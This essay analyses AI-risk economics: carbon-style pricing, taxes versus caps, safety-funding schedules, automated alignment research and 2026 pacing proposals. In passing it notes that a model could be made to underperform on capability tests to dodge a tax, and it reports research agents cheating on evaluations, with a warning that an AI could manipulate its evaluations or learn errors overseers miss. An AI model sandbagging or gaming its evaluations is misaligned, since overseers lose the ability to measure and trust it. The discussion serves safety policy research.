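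Growth and interest rates favor spending later. The bond movements that Andrews and Farboodi found are too small to matter, since a tenth of a percentage point changes the yearly return on $1,000 by $1. But a fund that could earn over 20 percent on shares, as in Maresca's model, would do better to wait a year even with a 10 percent chance of the danger arriving in that time. This holds only if the fund earns those returns before the danger arrives, and much of the growth might come afterwards. It also assumes that a dollar buys equally useful safety work this year and next.

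## Whether AI risk could have a price like the social cost of carbon

A government could charge companies for the risk they create instead of planning their safety spending. Economists call a charge equal to the cost of the harm a Pigouvian tax, after the economist Arthur Pigou. It gives a company a reason to prevent harm whenever prevention costs less than the tax. The social cost of carbon is the best-known attempt to calculate such a charge for harm that falls mostly in the future. If AI risk had a similar price, companies would have a reason to work on safety now.

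### The SCC in American government

US federal agencies used the SCC to judge regulations, though the government has never charged it as a tax. They multiplied the tonnes of emissions a rule would avoid by the damage per tonne and compared the result with the cost to industry. Lisa Friedman reports in the *New York Times* that the SCC was $42 a tonne under Barack Obama, less than $5 in Donald Trump's first term and $190 under Joe Biden. A rule that avoided 10 million tonnes at a cost of $1 billion would have passed only under Biden.

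In May 2025 the White House's acting head of regulatory review ended the routine use of the SCC. In *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154*, Clark (2025) told agencies to consider greenhouse gases only where a statute plainly requires it, and normally to count only harm within the United States. He also told them not to put a monetary value on the effects of emissions, even where courts require them to quantify the emissions.

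Official discount rates changed too. From 2003, the White House budget office told agencies to use 3 percent for effects on consumption and 7 percent for effects on investment. The Biden administration replaced both with 2 percent in 2023, and Trump ordered a return to the 2003 rates, according to *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* by EDGI, a group that tracks changes to government websites. The EPA's software for valuing cleaner air still used 2 percent by default in autumn 2025, so the agency told its staff to enter the older rates by hand. Preventing the $1,000 flood a century from now is worth $138 today at 2 percent, about $52 at 3 percent and about $1.15 at 7 percent.

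In February 2026 the EPA repealed its finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, along with all greenhouse gas standards for vehicles. It left climate damage out of its cost-benefit analysis, arguing that the extra warming would be smaller than the uncertainty in the estimates. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding*, a 2026 series on the repeals, replies that small effects from many policies add up, and that analysts should show the uncertainty rather than ignore the effect.

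The EPA claimed that the vehicle repeal would make Americans up to $1 trillion better off over 25 years, while Resources for the Future calculates a loss of at least $700 billion from repealing the standards for cars and other light vehicles alone. Knowledge at Wharton's *The True Cost of Scrapping Vehicle Emissions Standards* (2026) reports a similar loss of $670 billion. Climate damage explains only part of the disagreement, because the EPA also counted only the first two and a half years of drivers' fuel savings.

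In September the EPA repealed most of its 2024 limits on power plants, claiming savings of up to $310 billion. It also proposes to repeal the remaining limits, calling the harm "too uncertain, conjectural, remote, and convoluted" to attribute to American power plants (EPA 2026).

Distance in time can't be the whole explanation, because the EPA has also stopped valuing some harms that occur soon. In January 2026 it announced that it would no longer put a monetary value on the health benefits of cutting fine particles and ozone, according to Harvard EELP's *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations* (2026). Resources for the Future estimates, in the November part of its series, that the health benefits lost through the power plant repeal are worth more than twice the EPA's claimed savings.

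### What moved the number

Science accounts for only part of these changes. Inflation raised the Obama figure from $42 to about $51, and $190 is 3.7 times that. The main discount rate fell from 3 to 2 percent, which nearly doubles the SCC in DICE-2023. Newer research on damage and the climate would account for the rest, slightly less than a doubling. This split is rough because the government used other models.

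Officials in Trump's first term lowered the social cost of carbon without any new climate science. They kept the existing models but counted only harm within the United States and used discount rates of 3 and 7 percent. If Americans suffer about a seventh of the damage, counting only domestic harm reduces $42 to $6, and the 7 percent rate removes most of the rest. Whether to count harm to foreigners is mainly a question of values, though a country that ignores the harm it does abroad can expect other countries to ignore the harm they do to it.

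The 2025 decision was political. Clark listed many uncertainties, from the right discount rate to whether emissions are changing the climate at all, but he offered no new estimate of the damage. Leaving a harm out of a calculation has the same effect as valuing it at zero, and doubt about whether a tonne does $50 or $180 of damage doesn't justify doing that.

An official price for AI risk would be at least as vulnerable, since estimates of the chance of catastrophe are more speculative than estimates of climate damage. The discount rate would matter less if the danger is near, but the choice between counting domestic harm and counting global harm could matter more than it does for carbon. If every life had the same value, a government that counted only American lives would set the price of extinction risk at about 4 percent of the global figure, because Americans make up about that share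 of the world's population.

### Why a tonne of carbon works as a unit

Companies can calculate their carbon dioxide emissions from the fuel they burn. A tonne does nearly the same damage whether it comes from a truck in Ohio or a power station in India, because the gas mixes throughout the atmosphere. One tonne also has almost no effect on the damage done by the next, because the world emits more than 40 billion tonnes a year. A single price can therefore apply to every tonne.

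The EPA uses some of these facts to argue against regulation, saying that the effects are global and that even eliminating all carbon dioxide from American power plants would make no meaningful difference to the climate. Both facts are advantages for pricing, however, because a company that does a small part of the damage pays a small part of the total charge, and nobody has to trace its emissions to a particular flood.

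Fine particles are harder to price because they harm people downwind, so the damage depends on where they are released. A tonne of soot released beside a city kills more people than a tonne released in a desert, so a uniform national charge would be too low in some places and too high in others. Resources for the Future expects the deaths and illness from the 2026 repeals to fall mainly on the Midwest and East. AI risk has the same problem, except that it varies with how a developer builds and guards its systems as well as where it runs them.

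### What the unit of AI risk would be

Compute is the easiest candidate to measure. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) point out that utilities already meter data centres' electricity use, though it is hard to separate AI from other computing. They also warn that a tax on a proxy can misprice harm that varies with context.

The mispricing could be large. Suppose two companies use the same amount of compute to train a model. One tests its model thoroughly and keeps it isolated, and has a 1-in-1,000,000 chance of causing human extinction. The other does neither, and has a 1-in-100,000 chance. If we count only American lives, valued at $3.4 quadrillion as before, the expected harm is $3.4 billion from the careful company and $34 billion from the careless one. A compute tax set at the average would charge each of them $18.7 billion. The careful company would pay more than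 five times what it should, and the careless company only a little over half.

The tax would also give the careless company no reason to improve its safeguards. The company could remove 90 percent of the risk and still owe $18.7 billion. It could lower its bill only by using less compute, even if it took that compute from safety research. Compute becomes a worse measure of danger as algorithms improve, because a company can reach the same ability with less compute.

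A government could instead tax developers for each step in capability, such as a doubling of METR's time horizon. That measure would remain relevant as algorithms improved, but the steps do not all carry the same risk. Going from one-minute tasks to two-minute tasks is harmless, while a later doubling might allow a model to take over AI research. A developer could also avoid the tax by making its model do badly on the test.

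A tax on each month of hazard would match the harm most closely. It would equal the chance of catastrophe that month multiplied by the loss, so every effective safeguard would lower it. If that chance were 1 in 100,000, the charge for American lives would be $34 billion for the month. At 1 percent, it would be $34 trillion, more than a year of US GDP. No company could pay that, so the tax would amount to a ban. The value of a statistical life is also a poor guide to losses so large. The main difficulty is that nobody can measure the hazard well enough to bill a company for it. Regulators can measure compute, but it is a poor indicator of the risk.

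### A tax on chips

A chip tax could still usefully raise money. Jones suggests one to fund safety research but does not propose a rate. He thinks the actions of AI companies have huge effects on other people, and that the result without government intervention is almost certainly inefficient.

A government could tax AI chips to raise money without knowing the harm per chip. If companies bought $500 billion of AI chips a year, a 2 percent tax would raise $10 billion, more than five times what philanthropists expect to give to AI safety in 2026. Congress could choose the rate to fit the research budget it wanted.

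Faivre and Cen see practical advantages in taxes. Governments already know how to collect them, and the US Congress can pass tax laws with a simple majority, while other laws often need more votes in the Senate. Fees on tobacco companies already help pay for tobacco regulation. The US standards agency, NIST, received at least $55 million for AI research in 2026, including up to $10 million for its Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Companies could, however, avoid a tax by moving their computing to countries without one, and the revenue might not go to safety unless the law required it.

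If chip purchases keep growing, revenue from a chip tax will grow too, and a research programme that relied on it would have a rising budget. To fund more of the research early, the government would have to borrow against later receipts or start with a higher tax rate and reduce it.

### When developers disagree about the risk

Governments could avoid choosing a unit by making developers pay for whatever damage they cause. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, test this idea in a two-period model. A developer can release an AI system to everybody immediately or try it on a limited group first. After seeing the results, the developer can release the system widely or withdraw it. If the developer and the regulator agree about the risk, a tax equal to the actual damage leads the developer to make the best choice in both periods.

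The tax fails if the developer is more optimistic than the regulator. Suppose a release would earn the developer $5 billion but might cause $1 trillion of damage. The regulator puts the chance of that damage at 1 percent, so it expects a loss of $10 billion and would prefer no release. The developer puts the chance at 0.1 percent, expects to pay $1 billion and goes ahead. Multiplying the tax by ten would stop this developer, but it would overcharge a developer who shared the regulator's view, and the regulator can't tell the two developers apart.

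Charging the developer $10 billion in advance would prevent the release, but it would not settle how much to test. An optimistic developer expects a test to go well and lead to a profitable release, so it wants to try the system on more people than the regulator would. To correct for this, the regulator would need to know what the developer believes. Asking wouldn't help, because a developer could lower its tax by pretending to be more worried than it was.

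Guerreiro and colleagues find that a limit works better than a tax. The regulator caps the number of people in the test and then uses the results to approve or forbid a wider release, without needing to know the developer's beliefs. A tax could achieve the same result only if it jumped suddenly, for example by confiscating the revenue of a developer who exceeded the cap, and it would then effectively be a limit. Guerreiro and colleagues compare their test stage to Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026.

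They judge what is best by the regulator's beliefs. If the optimistic developer is right, the cap only delays a useful product. They also note that Gans found advance taxes fully efficient in a different model of uncertain harm, so the case against taxes depends on developers holding different beliefs that regulators can't observe.

Making a company pay after an existential catastrophe fails even if everyone agrees about the risk. A company worth $1 trillion could pay less than 0.03 percent of $3.4 quadrillion in damages, and after human extinction nobody would be left to collect the money. The proposed test also assumes that the regulator can withdraw the system if something goes wrong. If the first release is irreversible, the model's best policy is to allow systems whose expected benefits exceed their expected harm and forbid the rest. The regulator then needs an estimate of the chance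 of catastrophe, just as it would to set a tax.

### Prices against limits

Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) compares taxes with limits when regulators are unsure what it will cost companies to reduce a harm. A tax fixes what companies pay for the last tonne they emit but leaves the amount they emit uncertain, while a limit fixes the amount but leaves the cost of meeting it uncertain.

Suppose a regulator expects that cutting emissions by 10 million tonnes is best, because at that point avoiding one more tonne would cost $10 and prevent $10 of damage. The cost of the next tonne rises by $1 with every extra million tonnes cut. The true cost turns out to be $4 a tonne higher or lower than expected. Under a $10 tax, companies cut 6 million tonnes if costs are high and 14 million if they are low. Under a limit that requires the 10 million tonne cut, they cut 10 million either way.

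The better policy depends on how quickly the damage from one more tonne falls as companies cut emissions. The table shows each policy's loss relative to the cut that would have been best given the true cost.

| Fall in damage per tonne with each extra million tonnes cut | Best cut if costs are high | Best cut if costs are low | Loss with the tax | Loss with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.25 | 6.8 million tonnes | 13.2 million tonnes | $0.4 million | $6.4 million |
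| $4 | 9.2 million tonnes | 10.8 million tonnes | $25.6 million | $1.6 million |

When the damage per tonne hardly changes, companies should cut much less if cutting is expensive, and the tax lets them do so. When it changes quickly, emitting a little too much is very costly, and the limit prevents that. If b is the slope of the damage per tonne, c the slope of the cost per tonne and σ² the variance of the surprise in costs, the average advantage of the tax is

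$$\Delta = \frac{\sigma^2}{2c^2}\,(c-b)$$

The tax is better when c is larger than b, and the limit is better when b is larger. Bourany (2023) points out in *Price vs Quantity* that uncertainty about the damage does not appear in the formula, as long as surprises in damage are unrelated to surprises in cost. So being very unsure how dangerous AI is does not by itself make a limit better than a tax.

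Most economists prefer a carbon tax to a limit on emissions, according to Hill (2024) in *Prices vs quantities under severe uncertainty*. Damage depends on all the gas that has built up in the air, so an extra billion tonnes in one year barely changes the harm done by the next tonne. However, Karp and Hoel (2001) report that in several studies of long-lived pollutants, a lower discount rate favoured limits because it gives the accumulated stock more weight.

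With AI, the damage could rise much more steeply. Suppose humans can control any model up to a certain level of ability but lose control permanently just above it. If a tax is slightly too low, a company might cross that level, and the money it saved would be trivial compared with the loss. A limit just below that level would prevent this.

That argument requires the regulator to know roughly where the dangerous level is. If there is a 1 percent chance that the dangerous level lies somewhere in the next ten doublings of compute, and each doubling is equally likely to cross it, then each doubling adds 0.1 percentage points of risk. Expected damage then rises steadily instead of suddenly, and Weitzman's formula no longer favours a limit. But 0.1 percentage points of extinction risk is an expected loss of $3.4 trillion, counting American lives alone. A tax of that size on each doubling would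 stop companies almost as surely as a ban.

Hill questions whether the formula applies when uncertainty is severe, because Weitzman assumed that regulators can assign probabilities to the possible costs and damages. Developers and regulators have no agreed probabilities for AI.

A limit doesn't remove the problem of the unit either. A cap on compute would treat the careful and careless companies in the earlier example alike, and a regulator who caps the monthly risk of catastrophe still has to estimate that risk. But enforcing a limit takes less information than setting a tax. A regulator must know whether the careless company's risk is 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 50,000 to tax it correctly, because the second figure doubles the tax. If the cap is 1 in 1,000,000, the regulator only has to establish that the company's risk exceeds it.

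## Spreading a safety budget over the years before advanced AI

While governments can use taxes or limits to change what AI companies do, a funder with money for AI safety, such as a philanthropic foundation, has to decide when to spend it. As in the earlier example of a fund earning 5 percent a year, a funder who waits can buy more safety work, but the danger may arrive before the money is spent.

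Waiting also leaves less time to train people and build institutions, which takes years. If a funder starts paying for doctoral students two years before the danger comes, they will still be in training when it does. Some research also has to happen in sequence. If a method needs four rounds of experiments, each lasting a year and building on the last, no amount of money can finish it in the final year.

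Diminishing returns are a reason to spread spending over many years. The best few projects in any year do more good per dollar than the fiftieth-best, so a funder who spends everything in a single year, early or late, pays for weak projects in that year and misses strong ones in the others.

### A two-period example

Suppose a fund of $100 million can pay for safety research now and again in five years. Each time, four times the money produces twice the research. The chance of a good outcome rises in proportion to all the research finished before advanced AI arrives, and money left over is worth nothing. AI arrives before the later spending with probability p. Otherwise it arrives five years later, after the whole fund is spent. If G is the growth of invested money (1.28 over five years at 5 percent), the best share s to spend now satisfies

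$$\frac{1-s}{s} = G\left[\frac{1-p}{(1-p)+p\,(1+\delta)^5}\right]^2$$

The table gives this share for Stern's and Nordhaus's rates of pure time preference.

| Chance that AI arrives before the later spending | Share to spend now, δ = 0.1% | Share to spend now, δ = 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 44% | 44% |
| 10% | 49% | 50% |
| 20% | 55% | 57% |
| 50% | 76% | 79% |

Raising the chance of early arrival from 10 to 50 percent adds about 27 percentage points to the share spent now, while raising δ from 0.1 to 3 percent adds at most 3. The disputed value of δ therefore has little effect on when to spend, as in the earlier choice between spending this year and next.

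A near danger doesn't always justify spending more now than later. With a 20 percent chance of early arrival and a δ of 0.1 percent, the fund spends nearly equal amounts now ($55 million) and in five years ($57 million). That chance is equivalent to about 4.4 percent a year, slightly below the fund's interest rate. With a 50 percent chance, the fund spends $76 million now and only $31 million later. A higher investment return favors waiting. If the chance of early arrival is 20 percent but the fund could earn 20 percent a year, it should spend $39 million now instead of $55 million.

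A higher discount rate slightly increases early spending here, whereas in climate models it delays emission cuts, because a planner who cares less about the future can consume more today. The safety fund's managers have no other use for its money, so they can only choose which arrival dates for advanced AI to prepare for, and discounting gives more weight to the early ones.

### Cook and Corlouer's schedule

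Cook and Corlouer solve a similar problem with spending in every year. They track the fund's money M, its stock of research R and its influence I over AI developers. With their best guesses for the inputs, these change over time as follows:

$$\frac{dM}{dt} = rM - x_R - x_I$$

$$\frac{dR}{dt} = x_R^{0.3} - 0.03R$$

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = c(t)\,x_I^{0.2}\,I^{0.3} - 0.25I$$

Here x_R and x_I are yearly spending on research and influence. Doubling research spending produces 23 percent more new research. Existing research loses about 3 percent of its value each year, while influence loses half its value in under three years. The factor c(t) falls as more groups compete to influence developers, and Cook and Corlouer expect influence to eventually cost 50 times as much as in 2015.

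Research and influence together determine how well prepared the world is. The chance of a good outcome, Q, is an S-shaped function of preparedness, so extra work achieves little at first, then a lot, then little again. The fund chooses its spending to maximise

$$U = \int_0^\infty p(t)\,Q(t)\,e^{-dt}\,dt$$

where p(t) is the probability density of AGI arriving at time t. The discount rate d is 2 percent a year in the main case, with a plausible range of 0.5 to 5 percent. It mostly represents other catastrophes that would make the work useless, rather than pure time preference. At 2 percent, success in 2100 is worth 21 percent as much as success in 2022. As in the two-period example, a higher rate leads the fund to spend sooner.

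The user gives two points on a forecast, such as a 50 percent chance of AGI by 2040 and a 75 percent chance by 2060, and the program fits a curve with a long tail of late dates. The table shows roughly what share of its money the fund should spend each year between 2022 and 2030. The paper's figures for the hard case with later dates vary slightly from place to place, so the table gives them as ranges.

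| Difficulty of the safety problem (chance of success if AGI had arrived in 2022) | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (25%) | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium (10%) | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard (4%) | 35% | 6–8% | 5–9% |

If the safety problem is hard, the best spending rate is the fastest of all the cases when AGI is near, and among the slowest when it is far away. With little preparation, the world is on the flat early part of the S-curve. A fund that expects decades can save until it has enough money to reach the steep part, but one that expects only eight years has to start spending immediately.

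Spending in dollars can rise even when these percentages don't. Cook and Corlouer assume a fund of $4 billion that initially grows by 20 percent a year, because they count new donors as well as investment returns. A fund that spends 12 percent of its money in a year would still grow by about 8 percent, so it could spend more dollars the next year. Only the schedules for a 2030 median clearly start with more spending than the fund can sustain. The growth assumption was also fragile, because more than half of the wealth behind it belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose company FTX went bankrupt less than three weeks after the paper came out.

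Cook later drew nearly all the inputs at random to look for a schedule that did well across many possible worlds. The best simple plan was to spend about 8 percent a year until 2030 and about 6 percent after that, while funders at the time were spending at most 3 percent. The simulation used few samples, but it supported the direction of the main result.

The economist Philip Trammell, who has built his own models of when to give, thought the approach broadly right for someone who controls the whole AI safety budget. But he found mistakes large enough to make the numbers unreliable. One concerned an optional "fire alarm" feature that gives the fund some months' warning of AGI. Cook and Corlouer raise spending to the power of 0.3 before the alarm and 0.05 during it. If the user enters $1 million as 1, research looks equally productive in both periods, but if the user enters the same sum as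 1,000,000, research before the alarm looks about 32 times as productive as research during it.

Cook replied that the main results assume no spending after an alarm, but he had not yet worked through Trammell's other corrections. The table is therefore weaker evidence for any particular spending rate than for the general finding that earlier dates call for faster spending.

Trammell also pointed out that most funders control only part of the budget and have to consider how others will respond. If a large foundation is already paying for the best projects this year, a smaller one may do more good by saving its money for a year when the best projects lack funding. The decision is then a game between funders, which Trammell says partly explains why his own work reached different conclusions.

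### Saving until the date is close

Michael Dickens built an earlier and simpler model that recommends much slower spending. In the model, a fund decides once a decade how much to spend on safety research and invests the rest. Nobody knows when AGI will arrive or how much research will be enough. If the research falls short, everybody dies; otherwise, people benefit from whatever money remains.

Dickens's fund spends nothing in decades when AGI is very unlikely. It starts spending within a few decades of the median date for AGI, spends about 3 percent a year around that date, and slows down afterwards if AGI still hasn't come. If the median date is a century away, the fund saves everything for the first 50 years.

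Both models used forecasts that are now out of date. Dickens took a median of about 2050 from surveys. The Metaculus forecast for AGI was 2040 when Cook and Corlouer published, and 2032 by April 2026. Individual forecasters still disagree widely. Daniel Kokotajlo, who is known for early dates, has a median of 2030, and the philosopher Toby Ord has a median of 2038, according to Ord's essay in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026). They use different definitions of advanced AI.

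In both models, spending is faster when advanced AI is expected sooner. The earliest median date in Cook and Corlouer's table is 2030, for which they recommend spending 25 to 35 percent a year. Even that case assumed eight years of preparation, and their curve gives little weight to the first few years. When Dickens set the median ten years away, his fund spent 5 percent a year in the first decade and 1 to 2 percent after that.

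The models still differ at least fivefold, partly because they value money left over after AGI differently. Cook and Corlouer's model gives it no value, so there is no reason to save any. Dickens's model gives it some value, so the fund keeps some. In an earlier draft of his model, leftover money had no value, and the fund spent a much larger share each decade, in some cases everything. A foundation that wants money for other causes after AGI has a reason to spend more slowly, as in Dickens's current model. But if safe AI makes the world much richer, the leftover money may add little, and faster spending is the better choice.

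### Which work to do first

The value of waiting also depends on what the money buys. *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (Ord 2014) argues that people see distant dangers less clearly than near ones. Early research may address the wrong risk or the wrong kind of AI, or solve a problem that others would have solved anyway. Ord thought specific research could easily be worth less than a tenth as much in 2014 as later. Recruiting and training people and correcting the field's direction could be worth ten times as much if done early, because the benefits last and can grow.

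When he wrote this, expert surveys put human-level AI 25 to 35 years away. With less time left, early research is less likely to address the wrong problems, and the field has less time to grow. A field that grows by 15 percent a year is 66 times as large after 30 years, but only 2.3 times as large after six. So the argument for building the field first and doing most of the research later is weaker than it was.

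In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) gives another reason to prepare for AI arriving early, even if that is unlikely. If AI comes late, many more people will have worked on safety by then, so an extra year of work makes less difference. He assumes that the chance of solving a problem of unknown difficulty rises with the logarithm of the total work on it. An extra researcher-year then raises that chance ten times as much for a problem that will receive 1,000 researcher-years as for one that will receive 10,000.

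He compared AI arriving within 20 years with AI arriving 20 to 70 years later, using median guesses from colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The early case was 0.22 times as likely, but work on it was 1.5 times as relevant, and the late case would receive ten times as much work in total:

$$0.22 \times 1.5 \times 10 = 3.3$$

Extra work on the early case was therefore about three times as valuable as extra work on the late case. A second calculation assumed that work done now makes the whole field grow. This removed the advantage that early dates had because of total work, and made work on the late case about 1.5 times as valuable as work on the early case. Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two results.

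Newer forecasts change this comparison. If both cases are now equally likely and the other guesses still hold, the first calculation favours the early case, which covered the period until about 2035, by 15 to 1, and the second favours it by 3 to 1. Those guesses came from a handful of people and will have changed too, but the argument no longer depends on a small chance of early AI.

Ord now puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, with an 80 percent range of 3 to 100 years. On this forecast, a project that takes five years to produce results keeps about 80 percent of its value, so he still favors founding research fields and training students. He urges governments to prepare more for early AI, but thinks people who already work on AI safety may be neglecting projects that need five years or more. His view fits the almost level spending schedule in the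 two-period example. Someone with Kokotajlo's forecast would have less reason to start slow projects.

### How quickly the field can use more money

Funders can spend early only if there are people to do the work. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments to technical AI safety, security and field-building of $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025 and over $1 billion in 2026. It argues that organisations need time to hire and plan, so money is worth more to them today than in two years. Coefficient Giving also expects new donors to enter the field and wants organisations to be ready to use their money.

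*We need unhobbled donors* (2026) similarly argues that money arriving after elections and policy debates will have less influence than money spent before them. The argument is most convincing for opportunities with a known deadline, and weaker for research that would be just as useful two years later.

Staff time can limit how quickly funders increase their spending. Coefficient Giving says it is their main constraint, and has shortened its investigations so that each employee can approve more grants. The *AI safety funder bulletin* lists 70 employees at Coefficient Giving, or one for every $14 million of expected giving. The OpenAI Foundation has two, or one for every $125 million. If funders have to approve weaker projects to spend the money in time, diminishing returns will be steeper than the yearly totals suggest. But some early spending can make later growth easier by creating organisations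 that can use more money. Cook and Corlouer leave this effect out by keeping diminishing returns constant.

Money and skilled labour may therefore need different schedules. The research note *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* suggests that experienced people who can start immediately should prepare for very early AI, around 2027, and that funders should give more attention to dates around 2035, since tens of billions of dollars would be hard to use well in a year or two. Foundations can also save money for 2035, which researchers can't do with this year's labour.

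### Waiting for AI to do the research

The strongest argument for saving is that AI may soon do safety research far more cheaply than people can. Suppose that in the two-period example a dollar spent in five years buys ten times as much research as a dollar spent today. The best share of the budget to spend today then falls from 55 to 11 percent if the chance of early arrival is 20 percent, and from 76 to 24 percent if it is 50 percent. A large enough fall in the price of research can therefore justify saving most of the budget despite a high chance that AI arrives first.

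Automated safety research already works on some problems. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes an experiment in training a strong model using only a weaker model as its teacher. In seven days, two human researchers closed 23 percent of the gap between the weak teacher's performance and the strong model's potential. Nine copies of Claude closed 97 percent in a further five days, for about $18,000. But the tests used small open models, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the gains did not carry over to production.

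In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI agents could reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and flattery. Teams of five Claude agents invented training methods, tried them on small models and improved them over many rounds. Experienced safety researchers also proposed methods for seven of the ten problems, after up to eight hours' work each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. At $4 an hour per agent, a team's model fees for that time come to about $130, compared with up to $1,200 for one person's eight hours. Neither figure includes the cost of computing for the experiments.

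The comparison is biased towards the agents, because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while each agent team's result was the best of about 150 attempts. Even so, the agents' methods also reduced misbehaviour in larger models and in tests the agents had never seen. In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of a more capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. After 60 hours, the model scored 65 percent on an alignment audit, compared with 72 percent for the released version, which had Anthropic's full alignment training. These results are good evidence that some safety work will cost much less within a few years.

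All of these tasks came with a score that the agents could try to raise. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that much of safety research has no such score. Researchers can't test a powerful AI where it could cause a catastrophe, so they have to test it in safer settings and judge whether the results will hold in dangerous ones. If people judge this badly, an AI trained to win their approval may learn to make the mistakes they are least likely to notice.

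More research may not solve this problem. Suppose each of ten studies has a 20 percent chance of missing a dangerous flaw. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in ten million. If their errors all come from the same mistaken assumption, the chance is still 20 percent. Copies of one AI share training data and habits of reasoning, so their errors are more likely to coincide than those of ten separate human teams.

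Bowkis and colleagues therefore want more research now on how to check work that people can't easily judge, and on whether an AI trained on easy tasks will be reliable on harder ones. This early work determines how much the later, cheaper research is worth. If research becomes ten times cheaper but the funder can use only a tenth of it, the advantage of waiting disappears, and the best shares of the budget to spend now return to 55 and 76 percent.

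The experiments lend this view some support. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 2.4 percent of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting the same model in the hope of a luckier score. They warn that an AI trying harder to evade detection could manipulate its evaluations. Anthropic concluded from its own experiment that the main bottleneck is moving from having and testing ideas to designing good evaluations.

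People still seem to matter most in creating the benchmarks that research agents work on. In Chen and colleagues' tests, where people had already chosen the benchmarks, giving the agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) studied agents creating a new benchmark and found that people played a pivotal role, especially in coming up with ideas. A funder can reasonably save for later some of the money meant for problems where progress can already be scored reliably, while paying now for people who design evaluations and find ways to check automated research.

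## Safety compute and delay while AI is advancing fast

Unlike the funds in these spending models, AI companies and the governments that regulate them can affect when advanced AI arrives, because the computing power that trains stronger models could go to safety research or to customers instead. In 2026 several proposals called for them to slow AI development and use the extra time for safety. A planner who accepts that aim still has to choose how much compute to use for safety, in which months to use it, and how much delay to accept.

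### The pacing proposals of 2026

In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to help develop ways to pace AI development. About a week later, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* described four options. The simplest is a temporary pause, during which companies would use all their compute to serve customers. A longer-lasting rule would set minimum shares, such as 70 percent of compute for customers and 25 percent for safety research that the company must publish. Publication would discourage companies from passing off capability research as safety work, since competitors would see the results too. Another rule would let companies use only models at least nine months old to do AI research.

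The AI Futures Project would prefer a cap on risk, such as 1 percent existential risk per company per month, if outside assessors could make it work. That limit is loose, since three companies at the cap for 17 months would together create a 40 percent chance of catastrophe. The US aviation regulator, by comparison, allows a 1-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, joined the calls to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) argues that investing in risk prevention is no longer enough, and that companies must improve their models more slowly so that prevention can keep up. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) added principles for legislation. According to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz 2026), these include outside evaluators with employee-level access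 and a speed limit on AI that improves itself. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf 2026) doubts that the industry should regulate itself, and notes that Anthropic is currently leading the race it wants to slow.

The think tank IFP would pace AI development only once automated AI research passed a risk threshold. Companies would then have incentives to move resources to serving customers or to safety. All these plans shift compute away from capability research, but they differ in where it should go and when.

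### Danger per month and danger per advance

Slowing AI development can raise or lower the chance of catastrophe. State risk grows each month that a model of a given ability is in use, because the model has more opportunities to act against its developers' intentions. Step risk comes from each advance to a stronger model, whose properties nobody yet knows, however long the advance takes.

Suppose an advance adds 0.06 to the cumulative hazard and the current model adds 0.01 a month. If the advance takes six months, the total is 0.12 and the chance of catastrophe is about 11 percent. If it takes a year, the total is 0.18 and the chance is about 16 percent. A slower company is therefore safer only if it uses the extra time to reduce these risks. If its research halved both, the total over the year would be 0.09 and the chance would be under 9 percent.

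Gan's allocation model combines the two risks with a stock of safety knowledge, S:

$$\lambda = \big[h(F) + k(F)\,\dot F\,\big]\,e^{-S}$$

λ is the hazard rate per month, F is the capability of the best model on a scale from 0 to 1, and Ḟ is the monthly gain in F. State risk is h and step risk is k. Safety knowledge, S, reduces both in the same proportion. Adding 0.69 to S halves the hazard of the current model and every later one, so research finished in the first month protects people for the whole period.

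### Three uses for the same chips

The company in Gan's model starts with 50 percent of its compute in capability research, 5 percent in safety research and 45 percent serving customers. At full speed, its AI goes from automating software engineering to beating top experts in 18 months. Progress accelerates as compute grows and the models get better at research. Gan's equations imply that the first half of the capability scale takes about 15 months and the second half only three. Gan also assumes that three-quarters of the hazard falls in the second half, which at full speed is the last three months.

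At the starting share of 5 percent, half of safety learning needs no dedicated compute, since staff also learn by studying models already in use. The rest grows with the square root of safety's share of compute, so doubling the share to 10 percent speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

The regulator tries to minimize the chance of catastrophe within two limits. No level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late, and customers may lose only a fixed amount of services. Gan values services by the square root of the compute that customers get, adjusted for model quality. In the main case, the limit on lost services is 11.5 percent over the 18 months, or about two months of average service.

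The table compares ways of spending that budget when all the extra safety compute comes from customers. None of them delays any model.

| Schedule | Safety's share of compute | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 5% throughout | 75% |
| Constant share | 14.8% throughout | 57.7% |
| One change | 25.8% for about 12 months, then 5% | 52.1% |
| Up to eleven changes | Over a third at first, 5% from about month 15 | 51.0% |

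Giving safety a larger constant share of compute lowers the chance of catastrophe by 17 percentage points. Moving that compute earlier lowers it by almost 7 more, without leaving customers any worse off. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the best schedule lowers it to 14 percent. The cumulative hazard falls by about half in both cases.

These schedules front-load safety compute relative to the compute customers get. Under the schedule with one change, the absolute amount of safety compute also falls, by four-fifths at the switch.

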